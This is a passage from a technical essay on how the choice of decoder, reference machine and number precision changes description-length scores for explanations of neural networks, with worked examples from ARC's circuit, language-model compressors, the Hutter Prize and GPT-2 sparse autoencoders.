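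The invariance theorem holds here too, but the two constants are very different. The new machine can imitate the old one after reading a single 1, while the old machine needs a translator of about a million bits to imitate the new one, because the translator has to contain s. Testing the new machine on other targets would reveal almost nothing, since their descriptions would be only one bit longer than before.

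A decoder can give short codes to many chosen targets. If it reserves the first ten bits of the input, 1,023 of the 1,024 possible beginnings can each stand for a stored target, and the last one can pass control to the ordinary decoder. Each stored target then takes ten bits, and everything else takes ten bits more than before. A checker who reads the source code might notice a stored string of a million bits, but a stored explanation of 100 bits is much easier to miss in a decoder of a megabyte.

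Ordinary languages also make some descriptions shorter than others, even when their designers don't intend to cheat. A built-in sorting command shortens descriptions that involve sorting, but it uses up codewords that then can't be used for anything else.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through an example small enough to count every bit. Surprise accounting is ARC's method for scoring an explanation of why a given network behaves as it does (a two-part code, by contrast, only has to reproduce the behaviour). The score is a sum:

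total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences identified in the explanation, and the second measures how improbable the behaviour remains once we know about them. Both are in bits, and a lower total is better.

The example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The inputs feed two separate trees of seven gates each, an upper and a lower half. Every gate is an AND or an OR with two inputs, and some of the wires carry a NOT. A last gate combines the results of the two halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

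Without any explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.

We can first note that the last gate is an OR. Recording this takes one bit, because the gate could also have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each output now carries log2(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits of surprise. The total is 1 + 256 × 0.415, or about 107.25 bits.

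The NOTs in the two halves also follow a pattern. Each half has 15 wires that lead into a gate: eight from the inputs, six between its own gates and one to the last gate. Wherever an input wire has a NOT in one half, the corresponding wire in the other half has none, while the remaining seven wires match. Stating this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair of wires.

Corresponding signals in the two halves therefore start out as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. If every gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, the average correlation halves at each layer and is −0.125 at the last gate. The OR outputs FALSE only when both of its inputs are FALSE. At this correlation, the probability of that is 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.125, or about 0.219, so the probability of TRUE rises from 0.75 to about 0.781. The total is 16 + 256 × log2(1/0.78125), or about 107.17 bits, which is only slightly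 less than it would be without the 15 extra bits.

The last observation is that the lower half has an OR wherever the upper half has an AND, and vice versa. Stating this takes seven bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, "not (a and b)" means the same as "(not a) or (not b)", so the lower half computes the opposite of the upper half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the OR of the two halves always outputs TRUE. This leaves no surprise in the behaviour, so the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

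ARC then reveals that it made the circuit by choosing the gates and NOTs of the upper half at random, copying that half in negated form, and joining the two with an OR. ARC concludes that, barring a coincidence, the circuit has no further structure that a better explanation could use.

### The same circuit in other languages

The 23-bit figure depends on a language in which gates are either AND or OR and the explainer has to point out each matching pair separately. The next calculations, which are not ARC's, keep its circuit and accounting but change the language.

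Suppose the language has names for eight relations between two halves of a circuit, such as "identical", "mirrored" and "negated". Naming one of them takes 3 bits. With the bit for the last gate, the full explanation takes 4 bits, or 5 if it needs a leading bit to indicate that a named relation follows. Since codes correspond to probability distributions, using this language amounts to expecting the second half to be the negation of the first in one circuit out of eight. That would be reasonable for anyone who knew how ARC made the circuit.

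Now suppose instead that a gate can be any function of two inputs. There are four combinations of inputs and two possible outputs for each, so there are 16 types of gate, and identifying one takes four bits. The last gate then costs 4 bits, the seven pairs of gates cost 28 and the 15 pairs of wires still cost 15. The full explanation comes to 47 bits. (A gate type can absorb the NOTs on its inputs. If the language drops separate NOTs for that reason, the total is 32.)

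| Explanation | AND and OR only (ARC) | Eight named relations | Sixteen gate types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| Last gate is an OR | 107.25 | 107.25 | 110.25 |
| The same, plus the pattern of NOTs | 107.17 | 107.17 | 125.25 |
| Pattern of all gates | 23 | 4 | 47 |

The full explanation scores best in every language, by at least 63 bits. The ranking of the two partial explanations depends on the language. In ARC's language, pointing out the NOTs improves the score slightly. With 16 equally likely gate types, pointing them out adds 15 bits and saves none, because the output of a completely random gate is uncorrelated with anything in the other half.

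The same freedom exists for larger networks. One way to estimate a network's average output is to treat its internal signals as independent except for certain correlated pairs. The explanation is the list of these pairs. A network with 100 signals has 4,950 pairs, so recording a yes or no for each takes 4,950 bits. If the estimator has a built-in option to track every pair, an explanation that includes all of them takes one bit.

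When a reader asked why the OR gate takes only one bit to specify, Jacob Hilton of ARC agreed that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The figure comes from a reference class of circuits in which every gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR and every wire is equally likely to have a NOT. Hilton called this arbitrariness one obstacle to a formal theory of surprise accounting. He said ARC was preparing a paper on the question but had not resolved it. ARC also wants to allow explanations that use other reference classes, or several at once, which would give the explainer still more freedom.

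ARC's later work has not removed the obstacle. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a member of ARC writes that ARC's best guess is to communicate a network's structure through certain types of compression, using ideas from Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication. The sophistication of a string is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that specifies a set of which the string is a typical member, so it measures the structured part of a description and leaves out the random part. The post's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing network whose weights follow from the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed. According to the post, many of these thoughts are half-baked, and ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. The post defines Kolmogorov complexity relative to a fixed universal machine, but the choice of machine remains open.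 That choice affects the length, since a program for AlphaZero is shorter in a language that has matrix multiplication built in.

### The search for a natural machine

Most people would call the machine built to give the target s a short description unnatural. A mathematical definition of "natural" would solve the problem, and Müller tried to find one. The idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The ordinary machine needs a million bits to imitate the one built for s, but that machine needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary one.

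Müller turned this into a random walk among universal machines. The walk starts at any universal machine, which receives random bits as input. After each bit, the machine processes the rest of its input as some machine would, possibly a different one, and the walk moves to that machine. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is. Averaging complexity over all machines with these weights would then give a measure that did not depend on any single machine.

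The walk has no stable distribution over all universal machines. Müller constructed a sequence of universal machines in which the i-th leads to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i). The walk follows this sequence forever with probability at least the product of these terms, about 0.29, so it may never return to where it started.

For some restricted families of machines, the walk does settle. But relabelling the outputs of all the machines in such a family by a fixed computable rule produces a new family that works just as well and gives different complexities. Relabelling amounts to renaming what the strings describe. For example, a description of a box of gas can list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and neither order is mathematically preferable. Müller therefore expects every attempt to remove the constants to fail. The reordered vocabulary that turned 16 scattered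 tokens into a run was a renaming of this kind.

Delahaye and Zenil looked for several models of computation that produce similar distributions of outputs. Such agreement may indicate which complexities are natural. The resulting definition of complexity is stable relative to the chosen set of models, so it still depends on which models are included.

Another proposal is to accept only machines that have a short translator to and from some reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, object that the reference machine must still be chosen. Their results also show how much damage a machine with short translators can do to AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

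Leike and Hutter constructed a machine on which one environment has a very short program. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a fixed policy, but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. AIXI then keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from it, so it never finds out whether deviating would really bring zero reward. For ε = 1/1,000, this machine needs only ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. If the policy is simple, the ordinary machine also needs only a short program to imitate this one.

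The same trick can rig a score. Legg–Hutter intelligence rates an agent by its average reward over all computable environments, again giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Leike and Hutter proved that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, gets almost the highest possible score under some universal machine, and they call the measure entirely subjective.

### One code for all rivals

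One could conclude from these results that dependence on the language makes description length useless for judging explanations. If no machine is the natural choice, and for any explanation there is some machine that gives it a short description, then a description length reflects the language as much as the network.

Leike and Hutter note that the invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can affect compression and prediction, but that no such theorem can hold for the agent AIXI. When a predictor of a computable bit sequence gives more weight to continuations with shorter programs, the number of mistakes it makes is at most about the complexity of the sequence. A different machine therefore changes this bound by no more than a constant, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also explains. AIXI has no such guarantee because its actions determine which evidence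 it sees. This problem doesn't arise for a checker who counts the bits of a file.

A second reason for tolerance is that the bound on chance savings holds for any code the checker fixed before seeing the target, natural or not. It fails only when the choice of language depends on the target. A badly chosen language makes real structure harder to describe, but it doesn't make chance savings more likely. This is true even of the machine that favours s, because if someone builds it before the coin tosses, the tosses will almost never produce s.

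These arguments support using a fixed code to test whether an explanation has found any structure at all, but they don't show that the code ranks two such explanations fairly. Imagine a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens in which 12 end in "day": the seven days of the week and the words "today", "yesterday", "day", "birthday" and "holiday". A neuron fires on the days of the week and on "today" and "yesterday". Explainer A proposes "days of the week" with two exceptions, and Explainer B proposes "ends in day" with three. Each exception takes ten bits, and the few bits for the type of rule and the number of exceptions don't affect the comparison.

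One possible language has 256 named categories, among them the days of the week, so a category takes 8 bits. Endings take five bits per letter, plus five to mark the end. A's explanation takes 8 + 20 = 28 bits and B's takes 20 + 30 = 50. Another language has the same rules for endings but no named categories. A's explanation then has to list all nine tokens, which takes 90 bits, while B's still takes 50.

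A wins in the first language and B wins in the second, even though both explainers use the same language each time and the checker may have fixed either language long before anyone looked at the neuron. If the vocabulary later gains the token "payday", B's explanation predicts that the neuron will fire on it and A's does not. A decoder that contains a language model would have thousands of categories built in, so it would tend to favour explanations like A's.

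The invariance theorem does show when a lead is safe. Suppose that explanation A is shorter than B on machine V by more than c(U,V) + c(V,U) bits. Then

K_U(A) ≤ K_V(A) + c(U,V) < K_V(B) − c(V,U) ≤ K_U(B),

so A is also shorter on U. For lambda calculus and combinatory logic, the two translators add up to 747 bits. A lead of more than 747 bits in one of these languages therefore survives a switch to the other. The leads of 22 and 40 bits in the weekday example have no such protection.

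One code can be shorter than another by more bits when the target is larger. The theorem applies only to universal codes, and the codes used in practice are rarely universal. For a neuron that fires on 16 scattered tokens, the list takes about 44 bits more than the catalogue. For a million such neurons, the difference is about 44 million bits, and it grows with the number of neurons.

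## What may the decoder know before the description arrives?

The 126-bit description of the neuron with 16 scattered tokens assumes a decoder that already has the vocabulary. A decoder can hold far more than that, such as an encyclopedia or the weights of a language model. Conditional description length is the number of bits needed given what the decoder already holds. If z is that knowledge, then

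L(x|z) = min { length of y : D(y, z) = x }.

With z empty, this is the ordinary description length. If z contains x itself, one bit meaning "copy it" is enough. The second term of a two-part code, L(D|H), is also a conditional length, but there the sender has already paid L(H) bits for the model H. If the code lets the sender transmit z first and then x, then apart from a few bits

L(x) ≤ L(z) + L(x|z).

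A score that consists of L(x|z) alone leaves out the cost of z, which can be almost everything.

### GPT-2's activations from GPT-2's input

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its smallest version has about 124 million weights and turns each token into 768 activations at every layer. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculated that sending one layer's activations directly takes 5,376 bits per token, while sending the features of a published SAE takes 1,405. The SAE's reconstruction captures 93% of the variance in those activations.

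GPT-2's activations are a function of its input text, so a decoder that contains GPT-2 can compute them from that text. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so encoding the text takes at most log2(50,257), or about 15.6, bits per token. Arithmetic coding with GPT-2's next-token predictions makes ordinary English shorter than that.

| What the decoder holds | What the explainer sends | Bits per token |
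|---|---|---|
| Rules for reading numbers | all 768 activations | 5,376 |
| The same, plus the SAE's dictionary | active features and their values | 1,405 |
| GPT-2 | the text | at most 15.6 |
| GPT-2 and the text | nothing | 0 |

The 15.6-bit description is about 90 times shorter than the SAE's and has no error on a machine that repeats the arithmetic exactly. But it explains nothing, because a reader learns from it only which text went into GPT-2, and the decoder gets the activations by running the network that was to be explained.

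Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a related extreme, an SAE with a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. They give its description length as 13,993 bits per token, but they multiply two terms that their formula adds, and the sum is about 2,006 bits. Nearly all of these bits identify the text, and the code sends them again for every token. The dictionary for this SAE would be impossibly large, while GPT-2 does the same job with 124 million weights.

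Counting the decoder's size solves the problem only for small targets. At 16 bits each, GPT-2's weights take about 2 billion bits. The SAE's dictionary has 25,000 directions of 768 numbers, or about 0.3 billion bits at the same precision. GPT-2 therefore needs 1.7 billion more bits for its decoder, but it saves about 1,389 bits per token relative to the SAE, so its total is smaller after about 1.2 million tokens, roughly the length of ten novels.

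### Should a compressor pay for its weights?

The same question came up when researchers began using language models as compressors. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues combined several models with arithmetic coding and compressed one gigabyte each of text, images and speech. The text was enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. They reported a raw rate, which is the compressed size as a share of the original, and an adjusted rate, which adds the model's weights to the compressed size at two bytes per weight.

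| Compressor | Raw rate on enwik9 (%) | Adjusted rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Small Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, has the best raw rate but by far the worst adjusted rate, because the adjusted rate counts its 140 gigabytes of weights. Its raw rate is 14.7 percentage points better than LZMA2's, so at these rates it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of text to save as much space as its weights take up.

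Chinchilla's raw rates were 48.0% on images and 21.0% on speech (the paper's abstract has the lower figures 43.4% and 16.4%). It did better than PNG on images and FLAC on speech, though those formats were designed for images and audio. The small Transformer, trained on the first tenth of enwik9, was useless on other kinds of data and expanded the images to more than twice their original size. Building knowledge of one kind of data into a decoder shortens the code for that kind and lengthens it for others, as the Kraft inequality requires.

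Later work has not settled whether to count a model's weights as part of the compressed file. *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) describes "diverging views" on the question. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) leaves the weights out, on the ground that they add a negligible amount to the total size when the model compresses enough data. *Information Capacity* (2025) instead weighs a model's compression gain against the computation it requires.

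Other papers still counted the model's weights as part of the compressed size and looked for models small enough to compress well anyway. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) describes models with millions of weights that were trained on 165 gigabytes of data and then used to compress a gigabyte of data from different sources. With the weights counted, the best result on audio was 49% of the original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. *L3TC* (2024) presents a family of small text compressors in which making the model larger soon stops helping. The version with 12 million weights compresses enwik9 to 16.0% of its original size, or 18.4% with its weights counted.

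A decoder can also learn a large model without receiving it. He (2026), in *tufazip*, compressed enwik9 to 105,388,353 bytes with a Transformer of 163 million weights. At two bytes each, the weights alone would take 326 million bytes, three times the size of the whole result. He first trained a smaller model and compressed it to 4.33 million bytes, which count towards the total. The decoder copies this model's two trained layers into twelve and continues to train them on the text it has already decoded, as in a prequential code. Achieving the low total this way takes a lot of computing time. Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, gives a decompression time of about a week on two Nvidia B200 data-centre GPUs.

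### The Hutter Prize

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter has funded a contest since 2006 that charges for everything the decoder knows. The Hutter Prize goes to programs that compress enwik9 without loss, and its rules close most of the routes by which free knowledge could enter:

- The score is the size of the compressor plus the size of a self-extracting archive, which contains the decoder. The length of any command-line options counts too.
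- The programs may not read other files, dictionaries or the network.
- Each program may use at most 10 GB of memory, 100 GB of disk space and no GPU. The time limit is 70,000/T hours, where T is the machine's score on a standard speed test. On one of the contest's test machines, using a single core, this comes to about 49 hours.
- A new record must be at least 1% smaller than the last.

In the Hutter Prize, contestants may tune their programs to enwik9, and a program may fail on every other file. This is safe because any fact about enwik9 written into a program adds to its size, which counts toward the score. The contest's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, rejects even leaving a database of background knowledge out of the size count, because a good program should be able to extract such knowledge from Wikipedia itself.

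The Hutter Prize record in June 2026 was 110,793,128 bytes, according to the table in *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with fx2-cmix. In August 2026 another contestant submitted *cmix-obias*, which includes 23,002 bytes of weights trained in advance. These weights are worth including only if they save more than 23,002 bytes elsewhere.

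Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on the same file but counts only the archive and the decompressor, and sets no such hardware limits. Under these rules fx2-cmix takes 110,351,665 bytes, about 441,000 fewer than in the Hutter Prize, presumably because the benchmark doesn't count the compressor. It ranked third in March 2026, when the leader, nncp, took 107,261,318 bytes. When He submitted tufazip in September, it entered in second place, but by late November about a dozen programs that combine neural networks with other methods had better scores, according to Downing.

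The count still depends on the language the decoder is written in. Bowery (2024), in *Guidance for new contestants*, points out that the length of a compiled program changes slightly with the type of processor, which can affect the prize money. A small total also doesn't show what the program has learned. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, notes that nobody knows whether the winning programs have picked up syntax, meaning or just formatting.

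A decoder of a few hundred kilobytes adds little to the total size when compressing a gigabyte of text, but it would be thousands of times larger than an explanation of one neuron.

### Explanations in plain English

"Fires on Canadian cities" has 24 characters, so it takes 192 bits at 8 bits per character. It doesn't name any cities, so a reader has to supply the names and know that "London" probably counts in a text about Ontario but not in one about the Thames. A decoder without this knowledge could print the description but not apply it.

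In automated scoring, a language model supplies the knowledge. Call this model the scorer. The usual test correlates its predictions with the feature's real activity, but we can turn the predictions into bits as well. Suppose that the decoder has the text and only needs to recover whether the feature fires on each token. The scorer reads the text and the explanation e, and assigns a probability q to what the feature actually does at each token. Arithmetic coding then gives a total of

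L(e) + Σ −log2 q(a_i | text, e),

where a_i is "fires" or "does not fire" at token i. The scorer's weights, its instructions and the rule for reading off probabilities are all part of the reference code. A different scorer means a different code, even if the explanation remains the same.

In an invented example, a feature fires on 1,000 tokens in a text of 100,000, always on the name of a Canadian city. Scorer A recognises all of these names and gives firing a probability of 0.9 on them and 0.001 everywhere else. Scorer B does the same for the large cities but doesn't recognise ten smaller ones, which account for 400 of the 1,000 tokens, so it gives firing a probability of 0.001 on those. A second explanation adds the ten names to the sentence, which makes it 640 bits longer.

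| Explanation | Bits with scorer A | Bits with scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| None (a fixed firing rate of 1%) | 8,079 | 8,079 |
| "Fires on Canadian cities" | 487 | 4,412 |
| The same sentence plus ten names | 1,127 | 1,127 |

The short sentence is better by 640 bits under scorer A but worse by almost 3,300 under scorer B, even though the feature and the explanations are the same. Scorer B adds about ten bits for each missed token, so including the names soon saves more bits than it takes to state them.

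Measurements on ordinary text confirm that changing the decoder can matter this way. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports how well a language model compresses chat conversations with and without adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on a particular kind of text. On one group of general conversations, the model alone compressed the text to 20% of its size. An adapter trained on the same group brought this down to 13%, and adapters trained on other groups averaged 17%. Delétang and colleagues found that replacing the 1-billion-weight version of Chinchilla with the 70-billion-weight version reduced the raw rate on enwik9 from 11.3% to 8.3%. These differences of a quarter or a third are probably larger than many leads between competing explanations.

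Replacing the scorer means rescoring every explanation in the comparison. If the scorer is a commercial model and its provider changes or withdraws it, nobody can repeat the old check. Storing a copy of an open-weight model avoids this problem, though the arithmetic still has to be reproducible.

A powerful scorer may also predict a feature's activity without any help from the explanation. It might guess from the text alone that some feature responds to place names, for instance. The explanation should get credit only for what it adds, so the right baseline is the same scorer with an empty explanation:

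credit = L(activity | text, scorer) − [L(e) + L(activity | text, scorer, e)].

If the scorer contains the explained network and is given the identity of the feature in question, the first term is close to zero and no explanation can receive any credit. The earlier example of GPT-2 with its input has the same problem. This calculation makes the problem visible, whereas a score that reported only the second term would look excellent.

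### Three policies for the checker

The checker could count the decoder's bits, as the Hutter Prize does, so that storing a copy of the target in the decoder gains nothing. This also adds many bits to the score of any decoder that knows English. If all explainers use the same language model as their decoder, its size adds the same number of bits to every score, so the ranking doesn't change. Counting the decoder matters when explainers bring different decoders, or when someone claims that an explanation compresses the target in absolute terms. A size cap, such as the 1 MB limit in the challenge that Ribeiro and colleagues describe, is simpler, but anything that fits under the cap adds nothing to the score, and 1 MB is far larger than a 192-bit explanation. Even if the decoder's bits are counted, a decoder that contains the explained network can still score well when the target is large enough,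 since GPT-2 saves more bits than its own weights take up after about 1.2 million tokens.

Another policy is to freeze a decoder built before the target existed. Facts it already contains, such as the name of every city in Canada, don't count toward the description's length, but nobody can have designed it around this target. The bound on chance savings applies in full. For GPT-2, however, the policy would rule out every language model trained since 2019, because GPT-2's weights and many papers about its neurons have been public for years. The policy suits a newly trained network better, unless it is a modified version of an older one. A frozen decoder that contains the older version could run it and get nearly the right activations, so a short list of corrections would pass as a short explanation. A decoder may also have been trained on the test text.

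The third option is to give the decoder the text but not the network being explained. This directly rules out the 15.6-bit description and still lets the decoder use general knowledge. However, the decoder could contain a close substitute, such as a smaller network trained to imitate GPT-2. Such a substitute is hard to recognise inside a large decoder, and a ban on GPT-2's weight file would not exclude it.

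The ban also has to cover the description, because an explainer who can't use GPT-2 in the decoder can send its weights in the file instead. The weights add 2 billion bits only once, so even with every bit counted, the file is shorter than the SAE's description when the target exceeds 1.2 million tokens. The checker can keep the target well below 1.2 million tokens, or can accept the network as a legitimate competitor and require an explanation of its activations to be shorter than the network's weights plus its input.

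## How do number precision and the coding of active features change the score?

Ayonrinde and colleagues report 1,405 bits per token for an SAE on GPT-2 and 5,376 for the raw activations. Both figures are based on 7 bits for every number, and the SAE figure is also based on a particular way of encoding which features are active. Other reasonable assumptions change the ratio of the two figures by more than a factor of two, and they can reverse the ranking of two SAEs.

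### The SAE as a message

For each token, the message names the active features and gives the value of each. Let L0 be the average number of active features, D the number of features in the dictionary and B the number of bits per value. Naming one of D features takes log2 D bits, so the description length of the feature values z is at most

L(z) ≤ L0 × (B + log2 D).

The SAE for GPT-2 has D = 25,000 features, of which L0 = 65 are active, and it uses B = 7 bits for each value. Each active feature takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 for its value, so 65 of them take 1,405 bits. This is an upper bound because a better code may need fewer. The raw activations are 768 numbers of 7 bits each, or 5,376 bits.

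Ayonrinde and colleagues arrived at 7 bits by starting from 8-bit numbers and dropping the sign, since an SAE's feature values are never negative. GPT-2's own activations can be negative, so they need the eighth bit and take 6,144 bits in total. Mistakenly counting them at 7 bits each makes the SAE's description look 3.8 times shorter than the activations, when it is 4.4 times shorter with the sign included.

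Their third figure, for an SAE with one feature for every possible text, is 13,993 bits per token but should be 2,006. When a reader could not reproduce it, the authors explained that they had multiplied the 1,999 bits of a feature's name by the 7 bits of its value, instead of adding them. They pointed out that 1,999 bits would still be more than the ordinary SAE's 1,405. The ordinary SAE does still win, but the error exaggerates its advantage, which is a factor of 1.4 instead of 10.

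All three figures were calculated with a formula, not measured from file sizes. A checker who ran a decoder would have noticed both errors, because the raw activations would have lost their minus signs and the file for the one-feature SAE would have used about 2,006 bits per token.

### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

Researchers often use L0 alone to measure how simple an SAE's explanations are, but minimising L0 favours enormous dictionaries. In the extreme case, each activation in the dataset has its own feature and L0 is 1. The bound above also grows with dictionary size, through log2 D, so the shortest description usually lies between a narrow dictionary with many active features and a wide one with few.

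Ayonrinde and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different sizes and compared those that reached the same mean squared error on test images, 0.0150. They then rounded the feature values as coarsely as this error tolerance allowed. About 5 bits per non-zero value were enough, changing the error by only about 0.0001. For each feature, they counted how often each rounded value occurred and calculated the entropy (the average length of the best code for those frequencies). They then added up the entropies of all features.

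The SAE with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Wider and sparser SAEs memorised whole digits, and narrower ones broke the digits into small fragments. This is encouraging because the bit count makes no reference to strokes, but the result comes from a single small dataset.

The count also left out the dictionary, on the assumption that the dataset is large enough for it to add a negligible number of bits per image. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. At 5 bits per number, a dictionary of 1,000 features takes 3.9 million bits, or 65 bits per image, which is as much as four active features. Including the dictionary would make the memorised digits look even worse and might favour a narrower dictionary than the one that scored best.

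Two more examples from the same paper, given here with invented numbers, show how L0 and description length can disagree. Suppose features A and B are each active on a tenth of all tokens, independently. Describing them with two features takes 0.94 bits per token, with an L0 of 0.20. Adding a third feature for "A and B together" lowers L0 to 0.19 but raises the description length to 0.95 bits. If A and B coincide on 8% of tokens instead of 1%, the third feature shortens the description from 0.94 to 0.69 bits.

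The other example is a hierarchy in which half of all inputs concern animals, and half of those concern birds. An SAE with separate features for "bird" and "other animal" takes 1.62 bits per input. A code that first encodes whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird takes 1.50 bits. But its L0 is higher (0.75 rather than 0.50) because a bird activates two features.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) takes the opposite approach, measuring message length by L0 alone and treating the SAE's parameters as already shared by sender and receiver. Under this measure, an SAE often does best by merging concepts that tend to occur together into one feature. Requiring one concept per feature then increases either the number of active features or the error. Some of the advantage of merging may come from the measure,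 since the merged feature lowers L0 in both versions of the A-and-B example but lowers the bit count only when A and B usually occur together.

### Changing the precision

The next calculations are not from Ayonrinde and colleagues. They use the same GPT-2 example, with its unsigned 7-bit raw activations, and change one part of the code at a time.

| Bits per number | Raw activations (bits per token) | SAE (bits per token) | Ratio |
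|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 1,015 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3,072 | 1,210 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 5,376 | 1,405 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 12,288 | 1,990 | 6.2 |

Each extra bit of precision adds 768 bits to the raw description but only 65 to the SAE's, because the names of the features do not get longer. The compression ratio therefore rises with precision, towards a limit of 768/65, or about 11.8. This gives an explainer who wants to report strong compression a reason to use 16-bit numbers, even though the last digits are of little use when the SAE misses 7% of the variance.

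Number precision also changes the score in other uses of the formula. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) applies it to AI agents that exchange activations instead of text. The paper's SAE has 4,096 features, so naming one takes 12 bits. Replacing 512 numbers with 16 active features makes the message 8 times shorter at 4 bits per number and 23 times shorter at 32 bits.

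### Naming the active features

The list of 65 names records an order that has no meaning, just as the list of 16 token numbers did. The sender can instead sort the active features by number and send the set, followed by the values in the same order. Sixty-five features can be arranged in about 2^302 orders, so this saves 302 bits per token.

| Code for the names of 65 active features | Bits per token |
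|---|---|
| Yes or no for every feature | 25,000 |
| List of names | 950 |
| One firing rate for all features | 652 |
| Number of the set in a catalogue | 647 |

With 7-bit values, the catalogue shortens the whole message from 1,405 to 1,102 bits. Strictly, the catalogue also needs the number of active features, which varies from token to token and takes about 13 bits in the simple code for whole numbers. The firing-rate code does not need this number, so it is slightly shorter in practice.

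Real features fire at very different rates, and a code can use this too. If a tenth of the features accounted for nine tenths of the activity, giving the two groups separate rates would reduce the bits needed to name the active features from 652 to about 486. For MNIST, Ayonrinde and colleagues go further and calculate entropies that give each feature its own rate. They add up these entropies without looking for patterns across features, because they want a reader to be able to understand each feature separately.

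### Paying for the dictionary

The decoder also needs the dictionary, which at 7 bits per number takes 25,000 × 768 × 7, or 134.4 million bits. Only the sender needs the SAE's encoder, which computes the feature values. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token, so with the dictionary included it takes fewer bits in total than the raw activations only on texts longer than about 34,000 tokens. A dictionary at 16 bits per number raises this threshold to about 77,000 tokens.

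Encoding the order of features in the dictionary also wastes bits, since the features can be numbered in any way as long as the message uses the same numbering. Removing this freedom would save about 329,000 bits, or only a quarter of one percent of the dictionary. In the list of active features, encoding the order wastes a fifth of the message.

All these choices matter more when we compare two SAEs. Suppose a second SAE reaches the same error with only 50 active features from a dictionary of 2^20, or about a million.

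| Code | 65 of 25,000 features | 50 of 2^20 features |
|---|---|---|
| List, 3-bit values | 1,145 | 1,150 |
| List, 7-bit values | 1,405 | 1,350 |
| Catalogue, 7-bit values | 1,102 | 1,136 |
| Catalogue, 16-bit values | 1,687 | 1,586 |

The rival has longer names but fewer values, so higher precision favors it. With lists of names, it scores better at about 3.4 bits per value or more. Catalogue numbers help the SAE with more active features more, so with them the rival scores better only at about 9.2 bits or more. At 7 bits, the ranking therefore depends on whether the checker counts the order of the features, a choice that has nothing to do with GPT-2.

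The rival's dictionary takes 5.6 billion bits. Even with 7-bit values and lists of names, where the rival saves 55 bits per token, it needs about 100 million tokens of text to offset this. When a reader asked whether one SAE might be better at low bit rates and another at high ones, Ayonrinde and colleagues said they expected so when all features share one fixed precision, but had not tested it rigorously.

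### How many digits are worth paying for?

For numbers that summarise a lot of data, a principled choice that goes back to Rissanen is to use about ½ log2 n bits per parameter, where n is the number of observations.

The 10,000-bit sequence in which one bit in five is a 1 shows why. Its two-part code spent 14 bits on stating exactly how many 1s there are. The sender could instead round the frequency. If the rounded frequency is wrong by an amount e, the data take about

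n · e² / (2 ln 2 · p(1 − p))

extra bits, where p is the true frequency. For this sequence, that comes to 45,000 · e². The table gives the average over all the positions that the frequency could have between two grid points.

| Bits for the frequency | Extra bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.7 | 18.7 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| 14 | 0.0 | 14.0 |

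Six bits of precision are enough. The original code used eight more, which shortened the encoded data by less than one bit. Dropping them shrinks the whole description from 7,234 to about 7,226 bits, the same as with the prequential code.

Each extra bit of precision halves the rounding error and so divides the extra code length due to rounding by four. Four times as much data multiplies that extra length by four. One more bit per parameter is therefore worth adding each time the data grow fourfold, which gives ½ log2 n bits per parameter, plus a constant that the rule leaves out. For n = 10,000, ½ log2 n is 6.6. Sampling error leads to the same rule, because a frequency estimated from n observations is uncertain by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and finer digits describe only noise.

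In an SAE, this rule applies to the dictionary, which many tokens share. For a text of 34,000 tokens, ½ log2 n is 7.5 bits, close to the 7 bits assumed above. But the average feature is active on only 88 of those tokens, so errors in its direction affect only those 88. With n = 88, the rule gives 3.2 bits, which would more than halve the number of bits needed for the dictionary.

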